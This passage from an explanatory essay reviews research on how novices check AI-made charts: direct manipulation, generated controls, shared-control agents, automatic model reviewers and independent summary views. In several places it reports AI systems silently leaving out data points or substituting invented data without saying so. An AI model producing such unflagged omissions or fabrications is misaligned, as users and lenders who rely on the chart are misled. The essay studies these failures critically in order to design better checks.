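- The object of interest stays on the screen.
- Users act on it by pointing, dragging or pressing labelled buttons instead of typing commands.
- Each action is quick, small and reversible, and its effect is immediately visible.

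A fourth feature is that beginners can do something useful with a few basic actions and learn the rest later. Shneiderman's favourite example is driving. A driver turns the wheel, sees the view change and adjusts. Few people would want to type "LEFT 30 DEGREES" and then a second command to see where the car was pointing.

In 1997, Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences. Maes expected software agents, which learn a user's interests and act on the user's behalf, to at least partly replace direct manipulation. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) sets out both positions.

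Shneiderman wanted users to understand the display, feel in control and therefore take responsibility for their decisions. One demonstration plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. Unexpected lines appeared among the points, and the researchers suspected a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that all these cases came from one county, on one day, with the same drug charge. Shneiderman argued that nobody could program an agent to anticipate every pattern the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

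Maes replied that computing had outgrown this approach because the web was too large and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen, people had too many tasks to do everything themselves, and the typical user was now someone who could not program a video recorder rather than a professional. Such people would have to delegate, as a busy manager does to an assistant. In a press release for the second conference, CHI 97 (1997) summarised the opposing view that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

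Maes was right about the users. A novice who asks ChatGPT for a chart is delegating because they can't do the work themselves. But Shneiderman's point about responsibility still applies, since the café owner has to answer for the chart in the loan application. Delegating well also takes some knowledge, as Shneiderman's anecdote about the debate shows. A colleague photographed it without knowing that the autofocus camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and most of the pictures were blurred.

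Later designers mostly tried to combine the two approaches. Microsoft's animated assistant Clippy became notorious for offering unneeded help. In 1999, Eric Horvitz proposed twelve principles for "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty years of such systems for data analysis and found no agreed definition of the term.

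### Why a reworded prompt can break a chart

Direct manipulation traditionally assumes that one action has one effect. *Interaction-Augmented Instruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that generative AI breaks this assumption, because a single prompt can trigger changes throughout the result. When a user asks for a new axis, the model typically rewrites the whole chart, so any part of it may differ from the previous version. In their study of novices, Lee and colleagues saw unrequested changes often enough to give them their own code, "implicit changes". Their example is a request to change the axis scale that also changes the colours.

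Some invented numbers show how quickly small risks add up. Suppose a chart has 20 properties that the user wants to keep, and each has a 2% chance of changing whenever the model rewrites the chart. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 survive one request is

0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67

After three requests it is about 0.30. The user also has to check all 20 properties each time to know whether anything changed.

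Wording a request more carefully helps only to a limited extent. Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023) note in *DirectGPT* that a slight rewording can produce quite different results, and that models told not to do something sometimes ignore the instruction or even do the very thing it ruled out. A failed request also stays in the conversation, where it can influence later answers. Newer models follow instructions better than those of 2023, which lowers the risk for each chart property but doesn't remove the need to check.

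### Repairing one axis in two ways

Suppose the café sold coffee for 52,000 euros and cakes for 48,000, and the AI drew two bars on an axis that starts at 45,000. The bars are 7,000 and 3,000 units tall, so coffee appears to have sold more than twice as well as cakes, although it sold only 8% more.

The owner could write, "Start the vertical axis at zero." The model writes a new program, and the axis now starts at zero. But suppose the new program leaves out the step that removed the currency sign from some of the cake prices. Those sales drop out, and the total for cakes falls to 40,000. The coffee bar is now 30% taller than the cake bar. The owner expected the gap between the bars to shrink, and it has, so the repair seems to have worked. A new axis changes the height of every bar, which makes an unwanted change to one of them especially hard to notice. To catch the error, the owner would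 have to remember that the cake bar used to end at 48,000.

With a slider, the owner can move the start of the axis from 45,000 to zero. The software changes one entry in the chart's specification and redraws the bars from the same two totals, so the owner has only that one change to check. The coffee bar is now 8% taller than the other, and the owner can drag the slider back and forth to see how much the axis exaggerated the difference.

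Moving the slider can't restore cake sales that were already missing when the AI made the first chart. The owner also has to know that a bar chart's axis should normally start at zero, because the same slider could just as easily start it at 47,000.

### DynaVis: asking for a control

Ordinary charting programs have offered such controls for decades, but a beginner has to find the right one among many menus. *DynaVis* (Vaithilingam, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) makes controls on request. A user who types "move the legend to the left" gets the change along with a drop-down menu of other positions. The user can also ask for just a control, such as a colour picker for each company in a chart of share prices.

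DynaVis stores the chart as a list of properties. For each control, the language model writes a small piece of code that changes only one or a few of those properties. Using the control then doesn't involve the model, so the result is immediate and the same action always has the same effect. If a control filters the data, DynaVis adds a switch that turns the filter off so the user can see what it removed.

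The 24 people who tested DynaVis were not novices. All of them worked with visualizations at least occasionally, and 20 did so at least once a month. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists at two universities. Each person made five edits to one chart with DynaVis and five to another chart with a comparison tool, such as changing a title, filtering the data or cropping an axis. The comparison tool accepted text commands and had a few fixed controls, but it could not create new controls. Both tools used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

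| | Text commands and fixed controls | DynaVis |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that participants failed to complete | 7 of 120 | 2 of 120 |
| Average text commands per chart | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Participants with at least one failed command or faulty control | 18 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Average time per chart | 7 min 22 s | 6 min 36 s |

The difference in time was not statistically significant. All but one participant strongly preferred DynaVis, mostly because it made repeated edits easier. They used the generated controls about 13 times per chart, often to try several values before choosing one.

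The difference in failures is weaker evidence about controls than it seems, because eight of the nine failures happened on the same edit, cropping a range of dates. GPT-3.5 wrote the dates in a format that the charting software could not read, a mistake it made less often when writing a control than when rewriting the chart. The remaining failure is closer to the general problem with prompts. A participant wanted to compare Microsoft with IBM instead of Apple, and the model added a second filter that conflicted with the first rather than replacing it.

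Vaithilingam and colleagues tested whether people could make a change the instructions asked for, but not whether they would notice a fault the instructions didn't mention. The language model also writes the controls, and nine participants got at least one faulty control. A working control behaves predictably, but it can still be connected to the wrong property.

Novices might also struggle to ask for the right control, and are unlikely to request an aggregation menu if they have never heard of aggregation. Some participants who did not know charting terms asked to change the "visibility" of lines when they wanted to filter the data. In two cases, the model followed the literal wording and produced an incorrect chart.

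### DirectGPT: pointing at the part to change

DirectGPT keeps the prompt but lets the user choose what it applies to. In a story, for example, the user selects a repeated word and types "synonym". The model receives the whole passage as context but returns only a replacement for the selected word. The software then inserts the new word, so the rest of the text cannot change. Users can also drag an object into the prompt instead of describing it, reuse an earlier prompt as a button, and undo any step.

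Masson and colleagues tested DirectGPT against a copy of ChatGPT with twelve people aged 20 to 34, all of whom had programmed and used ChatGPT before. The participants edited stories, computer code and simple drawings, such as a smiley face, but no charts. Each person did 12 tasks with each tool, 288 in total, with a limit of three minutes per task.

With DirectGPT, participants took an average of 56 seconds per task, compared with 1 minute 57 seconds with a copy of ChatGPT. They wrote about half as many prompts (1.9 versus 3.7) and ran out of time in 8% of tasks instead of 35%. When they asked the ChatGPT copy to remove a smiley's nose, it often removed the eyes as well.

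The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Masson and colleagues report that people were 25% more successful with DirectGPT, but this figure appears to come from participants' own ratings of how close they got to the target (4.84 out of 5, compared with 3.89). Nobody else scored the results. For code, the ratings hardly differed, perhaps because these programmers could easily name parts of it in words, such as "the first inner loop".

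One participant said it was "basically impossible" to verify that ChatGPT had changed only what they wanted, and another said they read too slowly to be sure. DirectGPT makes most of that checking unnecessary. But the screen always showed participants what to change, and in the drawing tasks it showed the finished picture, so they never had to work out for themselves that something was wrong.

Masson and colleagues suggest that the approach would also work for charts, for example by selecting the axes and asking for a different font. Changes to the data would need more care. Enlarging a smiley's nose misleads no one, but a bar has to match its value. If a user could select the cake bar and type "taller", the tool would have to change the data or refuse, since otherwise it would make a correct chart false.

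### HiLSVA: handing control back and forth

The newest of the three tools is the only one whose evaluation included novices. *HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) describes a system for scientific images, such as 3D views of a storm or a body scan. An AI agent proposes a plan, which the user can edit and must approve. The agent then operates ParaView, a widely used visualization program. The user can take over ParaView's controls at any time and then hand them back. HiLSVA saves the program's state at every step, so the user can return to an earlier version with one click.

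In one example, the user asks for an image of the bones in a CT scan of a foot. The user then has the agent find a labelled anatomical picture on the web, compares the two and sees that the toe bones are only partly visible. Fixing this with a prompt would mean naming exact threshold values, so the user adjusts the image by hand until the bones appear. The controls make the repair easy, but the user notices the problem by checking the anatomical picture.

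Twelve people took part in the study: three visualization experts, four scientists and five novices with no expertise in visualization or in the subjects of the data. Each did three tasks, one in each of three modes. In the first mode, the agent worked almost alone. In the second, the user could guide it. In the third, the agent also drew on earlier sessions and asked the user for feedback when it was unsure. Participants then did a fourth task in a mode they chose.

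| Mode | Average time | Chosen for the fourth task | Novices among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works almost alone | 9.8 minutes | 7 | 2 |
| User can guide the agent | 11.7 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| Agent also asks for feedback | 13.5 minutes | 3 | 1 |

Two of the five novices chose to leave the work to the agent, compared with five of the seven experts and scientists. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that novices are especially keen to give up control. The differences in time were not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

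Participants also answered 12 questions about what the images showed and got 11.75 right on average. The five novices answered 57 of their 60 questions correctly. Ai and colleagues conclude that HiLSVA lets non-experts perform about as well as experts. However, the questions were too easy for this group to reveal much difference between novices and experts, and nobody answered them without HiLSVA for comparison.

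The results do not support the abstract's claim that shared control improved task completion, because all 12 participants completed the study and the accuracy scores combine all the modes. The researchers planted no errors and saw no invented values in the recorded sessions, so participants had little to catch. The study shows that novices can work with an agent that shares control, but it does not show that sharing control helps them notice when the agent is wrong.

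### Controls that nobody touches

Supporters of direct manipulation could still argue that it lets people verify a result by trying a different setting and seeing what changes. For errors in how data is aggregated, few checks are as easy or as convincing. If the two film charts in the Davis study had each come with a menu for the aggregation, either participant could have switched from the mean to the total and seen the trend reverse, without reading code or knowing in advance that the choice mattered.

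But the participant needs a reason to open the menu. In Shneiderman's example, the researchers clicked on the strange lines because the lines looked strange. A smooth line of falling budgets looks perfectly normal. Let *t* be the chance that a user tries the control and *s* the chance that trying it makes them realise there is a problem. The chance of finding the error is then

*d* = *t* × *s*

If *s* is 0.9, *d* is 0.045 when one user in twenty tries the control and 0.45 when half do. The lower rate matches the three attempts to verify data in 60 sessions with ChatGPT. People would probably open a menu more readily than write a prompt, but nobody has measured the difference.

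In the cost model, an editing control that always works makes checking more worthwhile, because users can fix every error they find. Since it doesn't fix errors they miss, it helps people most when they can already see what is wrong.

A faulty control can make matters worse. When Lee and colleagues gave Claude the novices' opening prompts, it often built small dashboards with tabs, pop-up values and checkboxes for filtering. In some of them, choosing a menu option did not update the chart correctly. A user who switches from mean to total and sees the same line could reasonably conclude that the choice makes no difference. These dashboards let users filter the data, but Claude had often left out some data points without saying so, and users can change only the choices that have a control.

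Controls also make it easier for users to make a chart show what they want. Ten of the twenty novices asked ChatGPT at least once to make a particular pattern stand out. Lee and colleagues found that the charts from those sessions were no worse on most measures of quality, so they treat exaggeration as a risk rather than an established effect. Still, a business owner who wants a loan could try the mean, the median and the total, and keep whichever rises fastest. The owner would understand the chart better after trying these options, but the bank would be no better informed.

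### Controls on the first chart

Lee and colleagues recommend that systems turn requests for repairs into predictable controls for properties such as aggregation, axes, filters and labels. Each control should change only its own property and preview the effect before the user accepts it. They acknowledge that the controls help only once someone has identified a problem, so they want them to appear with the first chart instead of after a complaint.

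A control can be useful even if nobody touches it, because it shows the current setting. A menu that reads "Average per film" next to the budget chart shows which calculation the AI chose, and opening it shows an alternative, "All films together". A plain label would show only the AI's choice. Everyday wording matters because a novice may not recognise "aggregation: mean" as something they have an opinion about.

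Vaithilingam and colleagues describe two older programs, Eviza and BOLT, that added a control whenever a request contained a vague term. If someone asked for the largest earthquakes in California, the program chose a threshold for "largest" and gave the user a simple way to change it. Users did not have to suspect a problem first, because the vague word triggered the control. These programs could handle only a limited set of phrases. A language model can handle far more, but it would also have to recognise which words are vague.

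A system could also have the user choose between charts before it settles on one. In another HiLSVA example, the user requests lines that trace the air flow in a tornado but does not know which settings to use. The agent produces three versions and prompts the user to pick the best. For the film budgets, a system could show the falling mean beside the rising total and let the user choose the one that answers their question. The user would then not need to be suspicious, though a novice might pick the more dramatic line.

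While DirectGPT works, it previews the edit by making the objects that the user selected or mentioned pulse. Masson and colleagues warn that these objects may not be the ones that change. For example, if a user asks to turn every circle blue except one, the exception pulses. They suggest marking each change for the user to accept or reject, as word processors do with tracked changes. For a chart, the system could compare the old and new specifications and list every difference. The café owner who asked for a new axis would then see that the system had also lowered the total for cakes.

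The number of controls has to stay small. Five DynaVis users found that the panel could become overwhelming in long sessions, even though they had made the controls themselves. A novice given fifteen with a first chart will probably ignore them all. For the café's sales, three might be enough: what each bar adds up, where the axis starts, and which rows the program left out. The third would be the most valuable because an entry such as "212 cake sales left out: price not readable" would give the owner a reason to check before anything in the chart seemed wrong.

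## Automatic chart review and independent views

A system can show a notice such as "212 cake sales left out" only if it has checked for missing rows. Lee and colleagues propose making such checks routine. A separate review step would compare each chart with written criteria before the user sees it, and send it back for revision if it failed. Their codes for chart problems could serve as a first checklist. ChatGPT flagged none of its own bad charts, so there is room for improvement. Lee and colleagues have not built or tested the review step, but other studies suggest how well it might work.

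### Fixed rules and model reviewers

Ordinary code can review a chart by applying fixed rules to its specification (the values and settings from which software draws it). A rule could reject a chart that uses eight colours for twelve products, or a bar chart whose axis doesn't start at zero. The same chart always gets the same result, and anyone can look up why a chart failed.

But someone has to foresee each fault, and some faults depend on the chart's purpose. Lee and colleagues' codebook includes the analysis problem of using a film's takings instead of its return on investment to advise an investor. A chart of takings breaks no general rule, and it would be fine for showing someone which films were popular.

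The other way is to have a model look at the finished image and write an assessment. A model reviewer can comment on problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a label that hides part of a bar, but it can also miss faults or report ones that aren't there.

### How well models recognise misleading charts

In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 models on 2,336 tweets with charts about COVID-19. Other researchers had judged half of the charts misleading and half sound. In the part of the study closest to automatic review, each model was given the chart and its caption and told only that the chart might or might not be misleading.

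All the models did poorly. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect classification, they scored between 0.04 and 0.23. GPT-5.4, which did best, flagged 86% of the misleading charts, but only 56% of the charts it flagged were misleading, so it also flagged about two thirds of the sound ones. Google's Gemma 3 flagged 99.7% of all the charts.

Suppose one in ten charts is faulty and a reviewer with GPT-5.4's error rates checks them. A flagged chart then has a 12.6% chance of being faulty, hardly more than the 10% chance before review. A chart that passes has a 4.4% chance, less than half the original rate, but only 31% of charts would pass.

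These rates may not apply to a café's sales chart. Many of the tweets misled through their argument, for example by picking convenient dates or claiming that one thing caused another. Whether a chart is misleading is also partly a matter of judgment, so some of the false alarms may have been reasonable objections. A greater concern for novices is that the models gave similar kinds of explanation for sound and misleading charts, so a user could not have relied on the explanations to tell real faults from false alarms.

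Blasilli and Angelini also asked 11 visualization experts to assess 12 misleading charts each. The researchers told the experts what was wrong with each chart, and the experts rated how much various persuasive techniques and motives had contributed. The study therefore can't show whether experts detect misleading charts better than models do.

The experts and the models explained errors differently. The experts attributed most design faults to the way the chart turned data into visual features, and put more weight on the selection of data and the wording when the fault was in the reasoning. Most models attributed almost every error to the selection of data unless the prompt named the error. Even then, only GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick clearly separated design faults from reasoning faults as the experts did. Automatic repair depends on this distinction, since a truncated axis needs a new starting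 point, not more data.

Giving the model a written list of faults does not solve the problem. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, gave three models the definitions of many kinds of misleading element and asked which ones each chart contained. The test included 285 charts from which the researchers had removed the misleading element. Claude Opus 4.5 still reported 250 faults in these charts, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 3 Flash 625, or 0.9 to 2.2 per chart. The researchers may have overlooked some real flaws, but probably not enough to account for most of these reports.

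The same models did better than the general public on most questions in a modified VLAT, a test of visualization literacy. Reading a chart correctly and judging whether it is misleading are evidently different skills for models, as they are for people.

Two details of this test matter especially for AI-made charts. All three models did badly at recognising inappropriate aggregation in bar, line and area charts. Seto and colleagues also left out charts with missing data, because those charts did not appear misleading without an accompanying question. The café's chart has the same problem, since a reviewer that sees only the image cannot tell that the cake sales are missing.

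### Seeing a chart and reading its values

Automatic chart review is difficult partly because models still misread images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

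That is a share of the errors, not an error rate. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But they averaged only 86% when they had to answer every variant of a question correctly every time, so an automatic reviewer might flag a chart once and approve the same chart later. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses. Neither benchmark tested chart review.

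Charts have an advantage over photographs here because their specifications contain the exact values. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, tested a partial version of this idea. They made 800 pairs, each with a sound and a misleading chart of the same data, and asked ten models the same question about both charts. Upside-down axes misled the models most.

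The researchers then had the model write down the chart's axes, scales and values before answering. With this step, the misleading charts added 0.024 points of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point scale, down from 0.099. But the model still had to read these details from the image, so if it misread a bar, the mistake could carry over into the answer.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead let a model look up values in the chart's specification. Their method, Introspective and Interactive Visual Grounding, also has tools for zooming in, hiding a line or selecting a region. They tested it on 500 charts with 6,706 yes-or-no questions, such as whether one line crosses another.

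| Claude Haiku 4.5 could use | All charts | Vertical bar charts | Line charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image only | 77.8% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| The image and the specification | 80.2% | 85.3% | 70.9% |
| The image, the specification and the viewing tools | 80.6% | 84.3% | 72.9% |

The gains are modest. The "specification" in this test was the model's own reconstruction of each chart from an image, so if the model had rebuilt a bar of 60 as 40, looking up its value would return 40. Poor reconstruction doesn't fully explain the modest gains, because even among the charts the model had rebuilt well, accuracy rose by only about three percentage points, from 83.2% to 86.4%.

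The benefit also depended on the model. The smallest of four Qwen models fell from 94.8% to 87.0% when it had the tools, and the strongest barely changed. In a separate study, 11 of 12 researchers preferred an assistant with the tools to one that only looked at images. They rated their preferred assistant highly for citing correct values, but these ratings measure their impressions, not how often the values were correct.

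A system that has just drawn a chart from a spreadsheet has the chart's actual specification, so it doesn't have to guess it. It could compare every number in its commentary with the value used to draw the bar. This would catch errors in how the commentary describes the chart, but not the missing cake sales, because the specification contains the same low total as the bar.

### Raiven: a language with fewer ways to go wrong

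Rules can also limit what the AI can produce. *Raiven* (Irger, Hugie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the language model can only fill in a form and turn it into a short description in a specialised language, rather than write arbitrary drawing code. Conventional software then converts the description into a chart.

A user might ask Raiven for a scatterplot of horsepower and fuel economy. The software reads the file and gives the model only information such as the column names and data types, not the values. The model proposes a data source, a chart type and a column for each axis. After each step, fixed rules check that the chart type exists, that the file contains the column and that the two are compatible. If something is missing or unclear, the system prompts the user before continuing. The user can read and edit the finished chart description before the software draws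 anything.

The model never handles the values, so it cannot replace them with invented ones. It could still choose the wrong column if the rules allow that column on the axis.

Irger and colleagues compared Raiven with three general-purpose models on 100 tasks and gave each system one attempt per task. Three of the researchers scored the results on whether the requested views, chart types, columns and links were present and whether the system had used the real data. The highest possible score was 1.

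| Task | Raiven | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ChatGPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, networks and maps (40) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Scientific images, such as body scans (30) | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| A combination of the two (30) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| All tasks | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Most of Raiven's lead comes from scientific images. On the charts that a café owner might want, two of the general models were nearly as good. Every task stated its requirements exactly, so the benchmark did not test whether Raiven's questions help with an unclear request. The general models invented or replaced data in 2% to 4% of their outputs, while Raiven did so in none of its outputs.

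Seven visualization experts then recreated three printed dashboards, once with Raiven and once with AI tools they chose themselves. They reported less debugging with Raiven, and five of the seven preferred it overall. The other tools gave several of them convincing images of made-up data. One expert worked for more than 20 minutes before noticing that the data was fake, and another got an artificial skull instead of the one in the file. If experts with a printed target can take that long to notice, novices might never do so.

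Irger and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the model away from the data prevents it from detecting when something in the data makes no sense. In one chart, Raiven put time steps in alphabetical order, so that "t10" came before "t2". It also plots zeros and missing values as they are, so it would draw cars with zero horsepower as having no power, whereas Claude silently removed them.

### A row count beside the chart

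A system could show the user a second result to compare with the chart, instead of judging the chart itself. Lee and colleagues recommend independent views, such as a chart next to summary figures that the system calculates directly from the source data. If the two don't match, the user has a reason to look for an error even if they hadn't suspected one.

Suppose the café charges 4 euros for everything and sold 13,000 coffees and 12,000 cakes, but currency signs keep the prices of 2,000 cakes out of the total. A count from the original file would reveal the gap:

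| Product | Sales in the file | Prices in the total | Bar height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 13,000 | 13,000 | 52,000 euros |
| Cakes | 12,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 euros |

The owner can see that 2,000 cakes are missing without knowing anything about data cleaning. In the cost model, comparing two numbers takes a few seconds and is likely to reveal this error.

However, the system has to count the prices that went into the total, not just the rows, because the row count would still match if the program had blanked the unreadable prices. Counting also wouldn't reveal that the AI had averaged the prices when the owner wanted a total, since both calculations use the same sales.

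Claude's dashboards often included summary numbers beside the charts, and Lee and colleagues see this as a promising example. The numbers are a real check only if Claude calculates them separately.

### Two views with the same mistake

Suppose the program first saves a cleaned copy of the café's data, without the 2,000 unreadable sales, and then makes both the chart and the summary from that copy. The bar for cakes shows 40,000 euros, and the summary gives the same total, from 10,000 sales out of 10,000. The two views agree, but both are wrong because they leave out the unreadable sales.

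A comparison can reveal only errors that happen after the two calculations separate. Suppose that 10% of charts contain an error, and that 60% of those errors happen while the program prepares the shared copy. Even if the comparison catches every later error, the chance that a chart is wrong when both views agree is

0.06 / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 6.3%

A user who takes the agreement as proof would be giving it far too much weight.

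Starting both calculations from the original file helps, but does not guarantee independence. A good second view also avoids the step where the first could have failed. If the same model writes both programs, it may convert the prices the same way both times. Even an owner who adds up the column in a spreadsheet could get 40,000 euros, because a spreadsheet's sum function generally skips cells that contain text. Counting the filled cells would give 12,000, because it doesn't require reading the prices as numbers.

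Two views can also be based on the same misunderstanding. In the returned-orders task, a chart and a table could both correctly show that customers sent back five units, although the question was about different products. Lee and colleagues want systems to show the source data and calculation behind each view because agreement proves only that the views are consistent.

### One more output to trust

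One objection is that an automatic review is also AI output, which a novice can't check any better than the chart. The false alarms that Seto and colleagues found partly support this objection. So does the flight-simulator experiment, in which students often missed events that their automated aid failed to announce. Novices might give a reviewed chart even less attention than an unreviewed one.

How much this matters depends on what the user would have caught alone. Let *m* be the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *d* the share that the user would catch without it. If the user keeps checking and the two tend to miss different errors independently, together they catch

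1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)

If the user stops checking, the share of errors caught is just the reviewer's own rate, *m*. With a reviewer that catches half of all errors, an analyst who would have caught 80% alone does worse, while a novice who would have caught 10% does much better. The objection is therefore stronger for experts than for the people who most need help.

But an average can hide the errors that matter. A reviewer might catch nearly every missing label and no missing data. The novice would get tidier charts and could easily conclude from the review that the totals are right too. A message such as "No problems found" would encourage that mistake. A better message would list what the system had checked, such as the axis, the colours and the number of sales, and state that it had not checked whether a total was the right measure.

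False alarms can also do harm if each one triggers a revision, because a model that redraws a sound chart may introduce a fault. A system could reduce this risk by using fixed rules, where possible, to confirm the faults the model flags. For example, if the model flags an axis for starting at 45,000, a rule can check the starting value in the chart's specification.

### What the user meant to ask

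A reviewer cannot tell from the chart, the code or the data what the user wanted to know. The two film charts in the Davis study, one showing mean budgets and the other totals, could both pass a perfect inspection. Lee and colleagues accept that a review cannot fully assess a chart when the request is ambiguous.

A system can prompt the user for clarification, as Raiven does whenever a required part of the form is missing. All seven experts answered its questions, but several thought the questions could have been clearer, and Irger and colleagues expect that novices would need more guidance. Some experts asked for a "bar chart" when they meant a histogram, which shows how often values fall into each range. Asking them what type of chart they wanted might not have exposed that misunderstanding.

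Asking for clarification also works only if the system recognises that a request has more than one meaning. Dutta and colleagues found that telling a model to ask more questions also produces more irrelevant ones. Lee and colleagues leave open how a system should decide whether to ask or make a reasonable guess.

Everyday wording matters in questions as well as in controls. A novice is much more likely to be able to answer "Do you want to know what a typical film cost, or what the whole industry spent?" than "Mean or sum?"

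Novices may even be the best people to ask about some gaps in the data. If a café's file has no sales for November, neither a rule nor a model can determine from the file whether the records are missing or the café was closed for repairs, but the owner knows.
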